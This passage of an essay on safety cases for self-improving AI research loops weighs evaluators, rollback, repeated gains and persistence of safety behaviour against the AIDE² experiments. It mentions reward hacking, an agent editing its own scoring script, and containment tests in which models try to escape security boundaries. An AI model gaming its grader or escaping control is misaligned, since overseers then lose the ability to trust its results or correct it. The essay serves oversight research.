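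| Gains repeat and transfer | At least five runs from one starting point, with the first and last versions tested on fresh tasks | Every run gains, and the average gain exceeds the measured noise | Scores rise only on the tasks used for selection |
| Rare abilities, calibration and safety behaviour persist | Separate tests at regular intervals over many rounds, always against the original | Any plausible loss is below a limit set in advance | One of them falls below its limit, even if the average score rises |
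| The improved agent is a better improver | Old and new improvers rewrite the same agent on the same budget, several times each | The new improver's agents do better on fresh tasks | The new improver is worse, or improves agents faster than people can evaluate them |

**The evaluator.** Suppose people submit 300 pieces of work with planted faults and the evaluator rejects them all. If it accepted 1 per cent of such work on average, it would reject all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time, so its true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. This holds only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, so the agents used to attack the evaluator should be at least as capable as those in the loop and should have time to search for new tricks. OpenAI already tests containment in a similar way, by having teams of its strongest models try to escape its security boundaries or contact agents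 they should be isolated from.

Control Room can stop a job, but the data, notes and grades it has already produced remain. If each product of a faulty model feeds three later jobs, and each of those feeds three more, the fault could reach 243 jobs in the fifth generation alone. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as data it generated or work it graded, according to IT之家. Planting a fault and trying to trace it would show whether they can. Developers also need to keep a clean copy of the weights, data, harness and evaluator from before the run, stored where the agents cannot write to it.

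A loop that keeps its best-scoring version will nearly always show some gain on the tasks it used for selection, so developers should check that the gain repeats on fresh tasks. An agent that had not really improved would beat the original on fresh tasks about half the time. It would win three runs out of three with a probability of 1 in 8, and five out of five with a probability of 1 in 32. Five runs are therefore a modest minimum. Developers should use each set of fresh tasks only once, because a loop tested on the same tasks again can start fitting them too.

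If a test allows each new version to be 1 per cent worse than the one before, performance could fall by about 18 per cent over 20 rounds without any version failing. Comparing every version with the original would reveal this decline.

Finding no loss is also weak evidence if the test is small. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions about rare cases correctly, and the developer wants to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. With 300 questions, two equally good models could easily differ by 5 points by chance. If the errors on the two tests are independent, it takes about 1,800 questions to reduce that chance difference to 2 points. Testing both models on the same questions would require fewer, because many of the errors would cancel.

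Calibration and refusals need a similar limit. Refusals can fall while reasoning improves. The most useful calibration test for a research agent is probably to have it predict the results of experiments before it runs them.

**Handing over the improver's job.** If a new agent shows no advantage over the current improver at improving agents, the loop need not shut down, but there is no reason to replace the current improver with a less familiar one. If the new agent does better, the loop's gains could begin to compound. However fast the agents work, the next round should then wait until people have finished evaluating the last one.

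### What AIDE² meets

AIDE² is a good test case because Srikanth and colleagues built several of the safeguards into it. The table applies the five claims to their experiments.

| Claim | Met | Left open | Never tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | Private scores, fixed budgets and a fixed acceptance rule | Whether agents could influence the scoring | Deliberate attacks on the grader |
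| Halting and rollback | The system built each version on a recorded earlier one | Whether restoring old code would remove every effect | An unannounced stop or a planted fault |
| Repeated, transferable gains | Three runs improved their grades, and the main run's agents did better on outside benchmarks | How much gains vary between runs on outside benchmarks | Outside benchmarks for the other two runs' agents |
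| Persistence | Reward hacking fell on a separate set of tasks | Which rewrites caused the fall | Calibration, refusals and rare abilities |
| A better improver | The improved agent could run the outer loop without obvious harm | Whether it was better than the production agent | Handing over permanently and repeating the process |

The evaluator passes less clearly than the private scores suggest. The final agent sensibly repaired a scoring script, but an agent that can repair the scoring from inside the loop might also be able to damage it. Under the staged case, the loop would have stopped after the patch until people had checked it and moved the script to where the agent could not edit it.

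The two additional runs are useful, though their rising grades may partly be luck. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that one unlucky comparison can lead to a bad rewrite being accepted, which then skews every rewrite built on it. They reduce this risk by running each task several times and averaging the scores.

They also propose that an improved agent should replace the improver only if it runs the outer loop better than the agent that produced it. By this rule, their own agent should not take over yet, because the ignition test was inconclusive.

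The experiments are good evidence for running another loop of the same kind, with frozen models, scored tasks and a fixed improver. They provide no evidence about a loop that trains its own models, where the missing entries in the persistence row would matter most. Rewriting a harness can also weaken refusals, so even the existing system should get a refusal test.

### Cost and competition

Collecting all this evidence may be too expensive for any developer. Even a conclusive ignition test was too expensive for Srikanth and colleagues, and trials that train a large model cost far more. Splitting the budget across shorter runs helps a little, since five runs of 20 rewrites cost about as much as one run of 100 and show whether gains repeat. But in AIDE²'s main run, only two of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first 20 steps, so short runs would miss many later gains.

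Developers can also run the full set of tests on small models, where repeated runs are practical, and check a few of the results on a large one. This is reasonable for the evaluator and for rollback, which depend mostly on software and access rights. It is riskier for persistence, because small and large models can react differently to the same training. If a test needs too much compute at the scale that matters, the claim remains unproven at that scale, but the developer can still run a more limited loop that the evidence supports.

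Competition is a harder problem. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A careful company could lose its lead to a careless one, which would then run the same loop with fewer tests.

Companies have a commercial reason to use a sound evaluator and repeat their runs, because mistaking luck for progress wastes computing power on bad rewrites. They have less commercial reason to check whether the loop has weakened refusals in an internal research agent, so shared rules would help most with that check.

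OpenAI proposes a common standard requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI also wants international standards to define high-quality evidence, which would make companies' safety cases easier to compare.

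OpenAI prefers to set the levels using perplexity combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word or word piece as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. In research loops, a limit based mainly on perplexity could also miss any gain that comes from the harness. AIDE² improved its agent without changing the model's weights, so the model's perplexity would not have changed.

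### Evaluators that have to change

A fixed evaluator keeps the standard a loop is judged by from slipping, but it becomes less effective over time. OpenAI, for example, had to add new evaluations after its long-running model failed in ways the old ones had missed.

The evaluator can change as long as the loop doesn't control the change. Agents may propose a new evaluator, but people should pause the loop, approve the proposal, and use both the old and new evaluators to score the original agent, the current one and several rejected ones. Hugging Face did part of this when its agent found the faulty science grader and the researchers regraded the baseline as well. A new evaluator should also have to catch the planted faults that the old one caught.

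This works as long as people can understand what the new test measures. If agents eventually write tests that no person can follow, human approval becomes a formality, and the evaluator again depends on the systems it is meant to judge. An older, trusted model could help check the tests, but it may miss the same problems the newer model misses. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

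### Research that nobody can score

Most of the staged case depends on having a program that can grade the work. Open-ended research often has no such check, and the loop may build on a finding for many rounds before other scientists confirm or reject it.

Experts can review a random sample of the agents' conclusions. If 10 per cent of the conclusions are seriously flawed, a sample of 50 has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing none of the flawed ones. If 1 per cent are flawed, that chance is about 60 per cent. Sampling can therefore expose common errors but can easily miss a rare and serious one, and it works only if the reviewers recognise the flaws they see. Shadow evaluations like those of Kirgis and colleagues are more reliable but much slower.

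For work of this kind, the practical answer is to keep people between a finding and its use. Agents could explore freely, but a conclusion would enter the successor's training data, harness or evaluator only after an independent experiment had confirmed it or an expert had approved it. The loop would lose much of the speed that makes it attractive. OpenAI's stated position is close to accepting that loss of speed. According to Business Today, the company says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.
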